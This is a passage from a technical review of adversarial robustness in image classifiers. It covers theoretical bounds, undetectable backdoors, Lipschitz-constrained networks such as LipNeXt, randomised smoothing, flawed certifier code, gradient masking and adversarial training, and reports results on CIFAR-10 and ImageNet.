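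In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues, Shafahi and colleagues, and Fawzi and colleagues each argued that adversarial examples may be unavoidable in high dimensions. They all used concentration of measure, the fact that in certain high-dimensional spaces, almost all of the space lies close to any region that fills a fair share of it.

The cube of all possible CIFAR-10 pictures is an example. Its opposite corners are 55 apart in Euclidean distance, yet for any region that fills half the cube, at least 99.4% of the cube lies within 1 of that region. So if a classifier splits the cube into two classes of equal size, at least 98.8% of the pictures in each class are within 1 of the other class. This follows from the shape of the cube, so no training method can change it. Shafahi and colleagues proved results of this kind, and Gilmer and colleagues did the same for their spheres. On a sphere of radius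 1 in 500 dimensions, if a classifier is wrong on 1% of the surface, a typical point is about 0.1 from an error.

But most points in the cube look like static. Photographs fill a tiny share of it, and the 0.6% that the theorem does not cover could contain all of them. So Shafahi and colleagues' bound weakens as a class becomes more tightly packed, and real photographs may be packed so tightly that the bound rules nothing out.

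Fawzi and colleagues avoided this objection by assuming that a smooth generator turns Gaussian noise into realistic pictures. Concentration then applies to the noise, and the generator carries it over to the pictures. But a continuous generator that makes both cats and dogs must also make pictures in between. The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured suggest that real datasets contain almost no such pictures, so the assumption doesn't fit labelled photographs well, though it may fit other kinds of data better.

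Concentration also means that a score with a proved limit of $L = 1$ differs from its median by more than 1 on at most 1.2% of the cube, although it could differ by as much as 55 between opposite corners. Testing the network on random static will therefore show an almost constant function and reveal very little about its behaviour on other inputs.

### The price in parameters

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke used concentration in 2021 to prove what they called a universal law of robustness. Suppose a network with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples, each with $d$ input numbers, and that the labels contain some noise which the network fits too. Then, up to constants and logarithms,

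$$L \ge \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

About $n$ parameters are enough to fit $n$ examples, but keeping $L$ near 1 takes about $nd$.

The proof is essentially a counting argument. A smooth function is nearly constant on concentrated data, so any one function has a chance of only around $e^{-nd/L^2}$ of matching $n$ noisy labels. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions. For at least one of them to match, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

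For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, $nd$ is about 150 million. For the standard ImageNet training set, with about 1.3 million pictures of 150,528 numbers each, it is about 190 billion. Bubeck predicted at least 100 billion parameters for ImageNet.

The formula behind these totals scales inputs so that a typical one has length about 1, which means an $L$ near 1 protects against changes nearly as large as the picture itself. A CIFAR-10 picture of medium brightness has a length of about 28 in the usual units, so the common certified radius of 0.14 is only 0.005 on the formula's scale. If the scores have to reach +1 and −1, an $L$ of 200 is enough for that radius, and the formula, taken literally, gives about 4,000 parameters. So, at least under this law, a shortage of parameters can't explain why classifiers struggle at such small radii.

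The law also assumes that the inputs are concentrated like points on a high-dimensional sphere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and finds that about $n$ parameters may be enough for some data. For arbitrary data, it proves only the weaker bound $\sqrt{n/p}$. For worst-case data, it also proves a bound of $n^{1/d}$ that holds however many parameters the network has. With 50,000 examples, this second bound is about 224 for two input numbers but barely above 1 for 3,072. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have extended the original law to the losses commonly used for classification.

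These bounds all give minimum values for $L$. A network with a trillion parameters can have a small $L$, but the theorems don't guarantee that training will find one. Béthune and colleagues prove that if ordinary training drives the usual classification loss towards zero, $L$ grows without limit. If the architecture of a small network instead keeps $L$ below the minimum, the network fails to fit the noisy labels. The developer sees this failure as training error, and the architecture's limit on $L$ still holds.

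### The price in examples

A network that is large enough and smooth enough may still not learn the right function. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no learning method can find a classifier that is both accurate and robust from a realistic amount of data.

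For 50,000 training examples, the construction has 23 input numbers. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns one of two labels to each of the 4.2 million possible patterns. The last number is tiny, and its sign always matches the label. A classifier that uses the sign is right every time, but an attacker can set that number to zero. A robust classifier therefore has to get the label from the first 22 numbers, and the training examples cover at most 1.2% of the patterns. Because the rule is arbitrary, these examples give no information about the other patterns, so on average any method has less than 51% robust accuracy.

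Limiting $L$ exposes the problem, though it doesn't supply the missing examples. A classifier that relies on the tiny number is always within a tiny distance of its decision boundary, so its certified radii are also tiny.

Prach and Lampert also prove that if some classifier tolerates changes of up to $\delta$ in every input number, $37 \times \lceil 1/\delta \rceil^d$ training examples are always enough to solve the problem. For CIFAR-10 and a $\delta$ of 0.1, that is $37 \times 10^{3072}$ examples. Photographs are far more regular than an arbitrary rule, so the real requirement must be much lower. But more training data reliably improved robust accuracy in their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so a milder shortage of data probably affects real pictures too. This shortage seems to explain the trouble at small radii better than concentration or a lack of parameters does.

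### Checking a finished network

Someone who receives a trained network wants to know about that particular network, whatever might exist in theory. Complete verification always ends in a proof or a counterexample. Brau and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and colleagues that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, as is deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. No known method for NP-complete problems stays fast as the problems grow. Computing the exact $L$ of an ordinary network is at least as hard, as Béthune and colleagues note.

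Checking for monotonicity is no easier. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, a preprint from September, shows that it belongs to the same complexity class as checking robustness. An earlier study of rules extracted from networks had reached the same result for ReLU networks. Wurm's proof turns a logical formula into a network $g(z)$ whose output lies between 0 and 1 and is zero everywhere exactly when nothing satisfies the formula. He then adds an input $t$ between 0 and 1 and computes

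$$\text{ReLU}(g(z) - t).$$

If $g$ is always zero, this output is also always zero, so raising $t$ never lowers it. If $g(z)$ is positive for some $z$, raising $t$ from 0 lowers the output at that $z$. A program that could always determine whether the network is monotonic in $t$ could therefore solve the logical problem.

Checking a network is even harder when its weights are uncertain. Wurm considers a fault in the memory that holds the weights, and asks whether some combination of small weight errors and an allowed input can produce an unsafe output. This is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations has a real solution, even for networks without activation functions, where the corresponding questions about inputs are easy. Weight errors are harder to check because weights multiply the values passing through the network, while a change to the input is only added.

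These are all worst-case results about arbitrary networks, so a particular network may still be easy to check. A developer can also avoid the search by designing the network to have a proved upper limit on $L$, since a certificate doesn't need the exact value.

### Triggers that nobody can find

Searching for hidden triggers means determining whether some patch makes the network give the attacker's label to every picture carrying it. Wurm proves that for ReLU networks, with a finite list of permitted patch values, this problem is one level above checking robustness in the polynomial hierarchy, a standard ranking of problems by difficulty. Unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong, no scanner can always solve it with a manageable number of robustness checks.

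Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir used cryptography to prove in 2022 that whoever trains a network can hide a backdoor in it. The trainer adds a component that checks the fine detail of the input for a valid digital signature and changes the answer when it finds one. Anyone with the secret key can then alter any input slightly to get a different answer. Without the key, an inspector who can only run the network has no efficient way to find such an input or to tell the network from one without the component. They also proved that, for certain simple kinds of network, the inspector fails even with access to every weight.

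A proved limit on $L$ avoids this problem because proving it doesn't require searching for the trigger. A certified radius holds even against an attacker who has the key, provided it comes from a limit the inspector can verify from the weights.

Suppose the theorem applies even to an inspector who can see the weights, and an efficient checking program never falsely certifies that small input changes leave a network's answers unchanged. The program must reject networks with backdoors, because small changes do alter their answers. It must also reject honestly trained networks, because accepting them would distinguish the two kinds, which the theorem rules out. A buyer who wants a guarantee therefore has to ask for a different kind of network, one built so that a useful certificate is possible. Even then, the guarantee rarely covers changes as large as a visible patch.

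In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that one can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. They make assumptions about the function the network is supposed to have learned, but none about the network itself. In the simplest case that function is linear. To get the answer for a suspicious input $x$, one writes $x$ as the difference of two random inputs that each look ordinary, runs the network on both and subtracts the results. If the network is right on 99% of ordinary inputs, the difference is right at least 98% of the time, and repeating the procedure with new random inputs makes an error very unlikely. The network never receives $x$, so a trigger in $x$ cannot activate the backdoor. They have similar methods for polynomials and some other functions with a simple description.

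Smoothness is a much weaker assumption than simplicity, so it would be useful to assume only that the true function is smooth here. But if we know only that it has a small $L$, we can learn much about the right answer at $x$ only from inputs close to $x$. When the network also has a small $L$, any trigger that works at $x$ works throughout a ball around it, so the network's answers at those nearby inputs may be corrupted too. Linearity helps because it connects the answer at $x$ to answers far away, which the attacker has no reason to have changed.

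## Networks built with a guaranteed limit, and their certified accuracy

A useful certificate requires a bound on $L$ that is both proved and small. For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' constants is a proved bound, but it is usually very large. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin, 2025), two ResNet-18 networks, a common type, had bounds of about 196,000 and 52,500 after training on ImageNet, even though the training methods were meant to keep the bounds low. With a bound of 52,500, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of about 0.00013, which is one-thirtieth of the distance the picture moves when one colour value of one pixel changes by a single grey level.

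Multiplying the layers' constants assumes the worst case, in which every layer receives the change in the direction it stretches most. Tighter methods also account for how neighbouring layers fit together. Their computation grows with the cube of the number of activations, but they work well on small networks. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, ul Abdeen and colleagues reduced the bound from 140.6 for an ordinary network to 9.8, with slightly higher test accuracy (97.1% against 96.5%). For larger networks, the usual solution is to build layers for which the product of the constants is already close to the true limit.

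### Layers that preserve distance

Dividing a weight matrix by its largest singular value limits its Lipschitz constant to 1, but it can weaken the network's response too much. If the resulting matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.5, a change in the second direction shrinks by half. If the same thing happens in ten layers, the change shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size. The bound of 1 still holds, but the scores barely change with the input, so the margins are tiny.

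An orthogonal matrix preserves every distance, so it doesn't shrink its input in any direction. A network that alternates orthogonal matrices with suitable activations can keep a slope close to 1 from input to output.

Ordinary training doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal, since it adjusts each weight without regard to the others. One remedy is to train an unrestricted matrix $\theta$ and compute the layer's weights from it. The first step is to form $A = \theta - \theta^{\top}$, where $\theta^{\top}$ is $\theta$ with its rows and columns swapped. This makes $A$ skew-symmetric, meaning that $A^{\top} = -A$. The weight matrix is then the exponential

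$$Q = \exp(A) = I + A + \frac{A^2}{2} + \frac{A^3}{6} + \dots$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Swapping rows and columns turns every $A$ in the series into $-A$, so $Q^{\top} = \exp(-A)$. Therefore $Q^{\top}Q = \exp(-A)\exp(A) = I$, which is the definition of an orthogonal matrix.

In two dimensions the result is familiar:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -t \\ t & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \exp(A) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos t & -\sin t \\ \sin t & \cos t \end{pmatrix}.$$

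This is a rotation by the angle $t$. Training can move $t$ to any value, and the layer will still be a rotation.

A computer has to stop the series somewhere. If it stops after $A^2/2$, the resulting matrix stretches every vector by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + t^4/4}$. For $t = 1$ that is 1.118, and ten such layers would have a Lipschitz constant of about 3 instead of 1. Singla and Feizi, who extended the construction to image networks, therefore needed more terms. Brau and colleagues point out that Singla and Feizi's layer also has to recompute the series for every input, which slows the network down in use as well as in training. Other constructions replace the exponential with matrix inverses or factorisations, which have their own drawbacks.

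### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt*, a network that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) describe in a paper of the same name, applies the exponential to each training step instead of to the weights. The optimiser computes the usual gradient and removes the part that would break orthogonality. What remains gives a small skew-symmetric matrix $\Delta$, and the new weights are

$$W_{\text{new}} = W \exp(\Delta).$$

The product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, so the weights remain so after the step.

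Each step is small, so a few terms of the series are enough. Hu and colleagues stop after $\Delta^2/2$ when the size of $\Delta$ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05. By the formula above, the stretching error is then at most two parts in ten million. These errors accumulate over many steps, so the optimiser replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after each pass through the training data. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

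Image networks also need to combine each position with its neighbours. They normally do this by convolution, which computes a weighted sum over a small patch, using the same weights everywhere in the picture. Making convolutions orthogonal takes a lot of computation. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution of a single channel (one number per position) preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the picture and possibly reverses the sign of its values. The theorem assumes that whatever leaves one edge re-enters at the opposite one.

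LipNeXt therefore uses plain shifts. It moves a sixteenth of the channels by one position in each of four directions, leaves the rest in place, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, known as clean accuracy, from 85.0% to 62.2%.

Its activation takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. The slope is always 1 or −1, so the activation doesn't weaken the signal as ReLU does. If it took the absolute value of half the channels, it would be equivalent to the MaxMin sorting activation, up to a rotation before and after. Every step takes little compute, and the largest versions have one and two billion parameters.

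### Training for wide margins

A network with a constant of 1 can still have margins close to zero, so the training loss has to reward wide ones. Certifying a radius $\varepsilon$ takes a margin of $\sqrt{2}L\varepsilon$, which is 0.2 for the usual radius when $L$ is 1. The hinge loss simply charges for any shortfall:

$$\max(0,\; \sqrt{2}L\varepsilon - m),$$

where $m$ is the correct class's score minus the best other score.

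Many recent networks are instead trained with a modified version of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Cross-entropy converts the scores into probabilities and is larger when the correct class has a lower probability. The modified version first subtracts an offset from the correct class's score, so that this score must exceed every other score by more than the offset to remain the highest. It then divides all the scores by a number called the temperature.

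Temperature strongly affects what the network learns. With two classes, no offset and a margin of 0.34, a temperature of 1 gives the correct class a probability of 58%, so the loss is still considerable and training keeps widening the margin. At a temperature of 0.1 the probability is 97%, so images the network already classifies correctly contribute little to the loss, and training concentrates on those it still gets wrong. Lowering the temperature therefore favours clean accuracy over wide radii.

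Fixing the temperature at 1 and raising the permitted $L$ has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained ResNet-18-type networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of $L$ and measured their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with input changes of up to 0.5.

| Limit on $L$ in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
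|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| None | 93.0% | No certificate | 0.3% |

Unlike rescaling a finished network, changing $L$ during training changes the radii, because the loss depends on the absolute size of the scores. At $L = 1$, the strictest limit, the network fits the data so poorly that its certified accuracy is lower than at $L = 4$.

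The row for $L = 128$ shows how pessimistic certificates can be. Fewer than 1% of test pictures are certified at a distance of 0.14, yet the attacks fail on about a third of all test pictures at a distance of 0.5. The attacks may have missed some successful alterations, but many of the uncertified decisions are probably stable. Chiron and colleagues also trained a network on attacked pictures with no limit on $L$, and therefore no certificate. It scored 61.9% under the same attacks, higher than any network in the table.

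They also had the training procedure adjust $L$ until the network's confidence matched how often it was right. On CIFAR-10, $L$ settled near 35, and certified accuracy was between about 26% and 35% in the runs they report. So a network's confidence can match its accuracy even when its certified radii are very small.

Newer losses are more selective about where they push for larger margins. LipNeXt uses one called EMMA, which sets the offset according to the current closest rival class. The loss for BRONet, a slightly earlier network, pushes less on pictures whose margins are already large, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

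### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify a classifier without limiting its architecture at all. Given a picture, it makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every colour value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning class has a probability $p$ above one half, the majority decision cannot change within a radius of

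$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. With $\sigma = 0.5$, a 90% majority gives a radius of 0.64 and a 99% majority gives 1.16.

The formula comes from a worst case. If an attacker moves the picture by a distance $d$, the classifier that loses votes fastest has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the movement. Its share of the votes falls from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - d/\sigma)$, which reaches one half when $d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Any other classifier that starts with the same share keeps its majority at least up to that distance.

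Brau and colleagues explain that smoothing is itself a Lipschitz constraint. The quantity $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes at a rate of at most $1/\sigma$ for any underlying classifier, even one whose scores are extremely steep or jump, because averaging over the noise smooths them. The guarantee covers only the majority vote, so it does not apply if a developer runs the underlying classifier once, without noise.

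Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from a sample and uses a cautious lower limit. Hu and colleagues report that certifying one image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network, so researchers have mostly tested the method on 1,000 images or fewer. Sampling also limits the radius. If all 10,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label and the permitted chance of error is 0.1%, the radius is about $3.2\sigma$. Using 100,000 copies raises it only to $3.8\sigma$.

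Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance takes many more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated for clear-cut pictures. If all 10,000 noisy copies of a picture get the same label, lowering the chance of error to one in a million only reduces the certified radius from $3.2\sigma$ to $3.0\sigma$, with no extra samples. The computing time smoothing requires is a more serious obstacle.

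Computing time is an especially serious problem when a system has to label every pixel, as a car's vision system might label road and pedestrians. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, cite a smoothing method that took 153,600 samples and 1,204 seconds for each street scene. Their own Lipschitz network computes a certificate for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image in less than 0.1 seconds. They calculate a radius for each pixel's label and assume that the attacker changes the labels with the smallest radii first. The squares of the changed labels' radii can add up to no more than the square of the alteration's total length. If every label had a radius of 0.1, for example, an alteration of length 1 could change at most 100 labels.

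*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certifying image classifiers nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing, by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. Smoothing at that speed would still need far more computation than a Lipschitz network, which needs only a single run.

The amount of noise, $\sigma$, is also difficult to choose. A larger $\sigma$ allows larger certified radii but hides more of the picture's detail, so the classifier makes more mistakes. One solution is to use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures, to remove most of the noise before classifying the result. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, credit this approach with the best certified accuracy at small radii.

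Sun and colleagues also choose a different $\sigma$ for each picture. An attacker could alter the picture to make a naive version of this system pick a different $\sigma$, so they also smooth the part that chooses $\sigma$, which gives a radius within which the choice cannot change. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the classifier's own, and the chances of error in the two steps add up. On CIFAR-10, this improved certified accuracy by 15.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 20.0% at 0.75, relative to earlier methods with adjustable noise, and added about 60% to the computation.

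### Results on photographs

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that smoothing and Lipschitz networks currently give the best results for changes measured in Euclidean distance. Hu and colleagues report these results for Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. The last row shows the unconstrained ResNet-18 that Chiron and colleagues trained.

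| Network | Parameters | Generated pictures added | Clean | Certified at 36/255 (0.14) | At 72/255 (0.28) | At 108/255 (0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large (2021) | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL Large (2022) | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
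| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| Unconstrained ResNet-18 | About 11 million | No | 93.0% | None | None | None |

The largest LipNeXt almost matches the ordinary network's clean accuracy, but it has about 45 times as many parameters and was trained on extra images. An unconstrained network of the same size, trained on the same images, would probably do better than 93%, so the guarantee probably still lowers accuracy.

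Adding parameters alone doesn't improve certified accuracy. Without extra training images, quadrupling LipNeXt's parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute a similar decline in larger versions to overfitting on a small dataset. Adding images from a diffusion model to the training set raised the 256-million-parameter network's certified accuracy at that radius by 11.6 points. Doubling the parameters after that added less than one point.

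Adding training images also brings diminishing returns. In measurements by Prach and Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

Results on ImageNet, with its larger pictures and 1,000 classes, are much weaker. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Generated pictures added | Radius | Clean | Certified at that radius |
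|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 0.14 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 0.14 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best clean accuracy here is 57.0%, well below the 66% of the ResNet-18 with a bound of 52,500, a much smaller network with no useful certificate. Training for a radius of 1 lowers clean accuracy by another 16 points. Shifting every pixel equally by less than one grey level is enough to reach that radius, at which the two-billion-parameter network certifies fewer than a quarter of the test pictures.

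LipNeXt's advantage at the smaller radius is also modest. BRONet comes within half a percentage point of it with about one twenty-third of the parameters, thanks to training on generated images. Hu and colleagues did not report ImageNet results for LipNeXt trained with such images, so the gap might be wider if both models used them.

Their experiments on 400 of the ImageNet classes show steady gains from wider layers. Making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, but required about 16 times as many parameters. Adding more layers helped less, and going from 64 to 128 brought no improvement. Despite these gains, certified accuracy on ImageNet remains far too low for a safety system.

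### Faulty certificates

All these percentages are valid only if a program computed the bound correctly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray found three exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo (*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, 2025).

They exploited one by repeatedly halving the weights in a network's second-to-last layer and doubling those in its last. The two changes cancel out, so the network's true constant stays about the same, but the code mishandled very small weights and computed a constant far too low. It then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42%, at a radius of 1.58, for an ordinary MNIST network with no special robustness. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified digits. Someone could publish such a network online, and a buyer who checked it with the official code would believe it was extremely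 robust.

A second flaw made the code certify any input whose scores are all equal. The margin there is zero, so the correct radius is also zero, but the code accepted any radius. An attacker who knows the weights can search for such inputs by gradient descent, and Tobler and colleagues found them for networks trained on three datasets. The third flaw was a rounding error that could make the computed constant exactly 0 for a network with tiny weights.

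A weakness in the underlying method is harder to fix than the flaws in the code. GloRo, like many other systems, uses power iteration, which estimates each matrix's largest singular value from below. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose, so that the vector turns towards the direction of greatest stretch. Stopping early can leave the estimates too low, and these errors multiply across layers. If the estimates for ten layers are each 5% too low, the computed $L$ is 40% too low and every certified radius is 1.67 times too large.

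A faster method in ul Abdeen and colleagues' paper has a similar weakness. It checks each matrix in only a small random sample of directions, which may not include the direction of greatest stretch. They claim the resulting bound holds with high probability, which is a weaker guarantee than a certificate normally implies.

Tobler and colleagues replaced these estimates with upper bounds and wrote a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs about the code. The certifier uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. This design rules out all three flaws, but some rounding problems remain outside the certifier, and it handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

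LipNeXt avoids power iteration because its matrices are orthogonal by design. But Hu and colleagues train it in bfloat16, which has only two or three significant digits, and Brau and colleagues warn that whether its bound is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole system. Nobody has shown that LipNeXt's certificates are wrong, but a careful buyer would still compute an upper bound from the trained weights at higher precision.

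### Stable decisions and correct ones

LipNeXt's best CIFAR-10 figure, 81.7% at a radius of 0.14, was measured on test photographs from the same collection as the training photographs. It is good evidence that the network would do about as well on more photographs of that kind. The network still computes a margin and a valid radius for each foggy picture or picture from a very different camera, but far fewer of the margins might be wide, and a wide margin might be for the wrong class.

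The figure doesn't count all of the network's stable decisions either. The remaining 18.3% of test photographs consist of 11.0% that the network classifies correctly but with a smaller radius and 7.3% that it gets wrong. Certified accuracy leaves out the wrong decisions, although some may be just as stable as the right ones.

The extreme case is a constant classifier, such as one that labels every picture "cat". It is right on 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, and its answer never changes, so its certified accuracy is 10% at every radius. It is also perfectly stable on unfamiliar pictures, but it labels nearly all of them incorrectly.

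## Smoothness penalties tested by attack

A developer who wants more accuracy than certified networks offer can keep an ordinary architecture and add a smoothness penalty to the training loss. The penalty gives no useful bound on $L$, so researchers attack the trained network and report its attacked accuracy, the share of test pictures it still classifies correctly.

### How the penalties work

The gradient penalty comes from a linear estimate of the damage an attacker can do. Suppose the attacker may change each input number by up to $\varepsilon$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Changing the $i$-th number by a small amount $\delta_i$ raises the loss by about $g_i\delta_i$. The attacker does best by moving every number the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss, for a total rise of $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of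 $g$, written $\|g\|_1$. Training then minimises

$$\lambda_1\,\ell(x) + \lambda_2\,\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|_1,$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the usual loss on the training picture $x$. If both weights were 1, this would be the estimated loss after the worst permitted attack. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, set them to 0.8 and 1.2. Training has to differentiate the gradient a second time, now with respect to the weights, and each batch takes about two and a half times as long as in ordinary training.

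The linear estimate is accurate only if the gradient changes little nearby. In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed a curvature penalty, which compares the gradient at the picture with the gradient a small step away and penalizes the difference. A local linearity penalty does something similar using only the loss. In the version by Rocamora and colleagues, the program makes two randomly altered copies of a picture and blends them. If the copies have losses of 1 and 3, a linear function would give an equal blend a loss of 2. If the actual loss is 5, the penalty is the squared difference, 9.

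All of these methods add a penalty to the training loss, so training can still produce a less smooth network if a better fit to the data outweighs the penalty. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) instead puts a hard limit on each layer's weights, so the constraint holds by construction.

### Steepness between the training points

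A small gradient at a training point doesn't limit how much the output can change a short distance away. For example, the score $\text{ReLU}(1000x - 1)$ is flat at a training example $x = 0$, so its gradient and curvature are zero there, and so are the penalties on them. But the score starts rising at $x = 0.001$ and reaches 9 by $x = 0.01$.

A bound needs information about the whole neighbourhood. If the gradient at $x$ has length $a$, and the curvature is at most $H$ everywhere within a distance $r$, then the change within that distance is at most

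$$a\,r + \tfrac{1}{2}H r^2.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $r = 0.5$, the first term is only 0.05, but if $H$ is 100, the second is 12.5. The penalties measure curvature at the training point, in one direction or between a few random samples, and none of these measurements gives the $H$ the formula needs.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this on ImageNet by following the straight line from each picture to an attacked version of it. They compared a network trained with the gradient penalty to an adversarially trained one, and found that the two had very similar gradients at the original pictures. Both networks became much steeper along the line, but the penalised network steepened more.

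The penalty can also fall without the decisions becoming more stable, because it applies to the loss and not to the scores. Suppose a two-class network has a margin of 2 on some picture, and someone multiplies all its scores by 10. Every decision stays the same, but the margin rises to 20 and the network becomes almost certain of its answer. The gradient of the loss shrinks by a factor of almost six million, and at still larger margins the computer rounds it to zero.

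### Hidden gradients

Most attacks follow the gradient, so a network with a tiny or misleading gradient can appear robust because the attack fails to find the inputs that would fool it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues saw this on a small scale in an ordinary ResNet-50. A ten-step gradient attack failed on 0.25% of 10,000 ImageNet pictures, or about 25. The gradient's average size was 0.03 on these pictures, against 3,021 on those where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack then brought the network's accuracy to zero.

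In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted, all presented as able to withstand an attacker who knows the network's weights. Seven had the same problem of relying on hidden gradients. New attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two defences both used adversarial training.

The attacks were adaptive, meaning the researchers studied how each defence worked and designed an attack for it. Some defences passed the picture through a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding the colour values. The output of such a step is usually close to its input, so the attacker can run the step normally but compute the gradient as if the step changed nothing. Other defences altered the picture at random, and the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws to attack them. Still others ran a long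 chain of computations through which the gradient vanished or exploded, and the attacker rewrites the problem to avoid differentiating through the chain.

Brau and colleagues describe the same history for input transformations, denoising steps and detectors of suspicious inputs. Each seemed to work against known attacks until someone tried a stronger or just better-tuned one.

Researchers now look for hidden gradients by checking whether attacks behave as expected. An attack that uses no gradients should not beat one that does. Adversarial examples made for a different network should work less well than those made for the network itself. More steps should not help much once an attack has converged, and every attack should succeed if the permitted change is large enough. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a tool that automates some of these checks and reports that it flagged 11 of 12 known cases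 of hidden gradients, although with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the linear estimate with an actual attack. It looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise the average, over the training data, of

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any one input number. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes several small steps that raise the loss, and after each step it pulls any number that has moved too far back to the limit. The attacked picture then serves as the training example.

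The attack used in training has to be strong. A single-step attack uses the same linear estimate as the gradient penalty, and training can find weights that make that one step harmless while other changes still fool the network. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an extreme case on CIFAR-10. With a limit of 4/255 on the change in each colour value, single-step training gave 61.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. At 8/255, accuracy under attack was 0.0%, although clean accuracy was still 84.9%. Starting the step from a random point raised accuracy under attack to 35.8% at 8/255, but it also fell to zero at 10/255.

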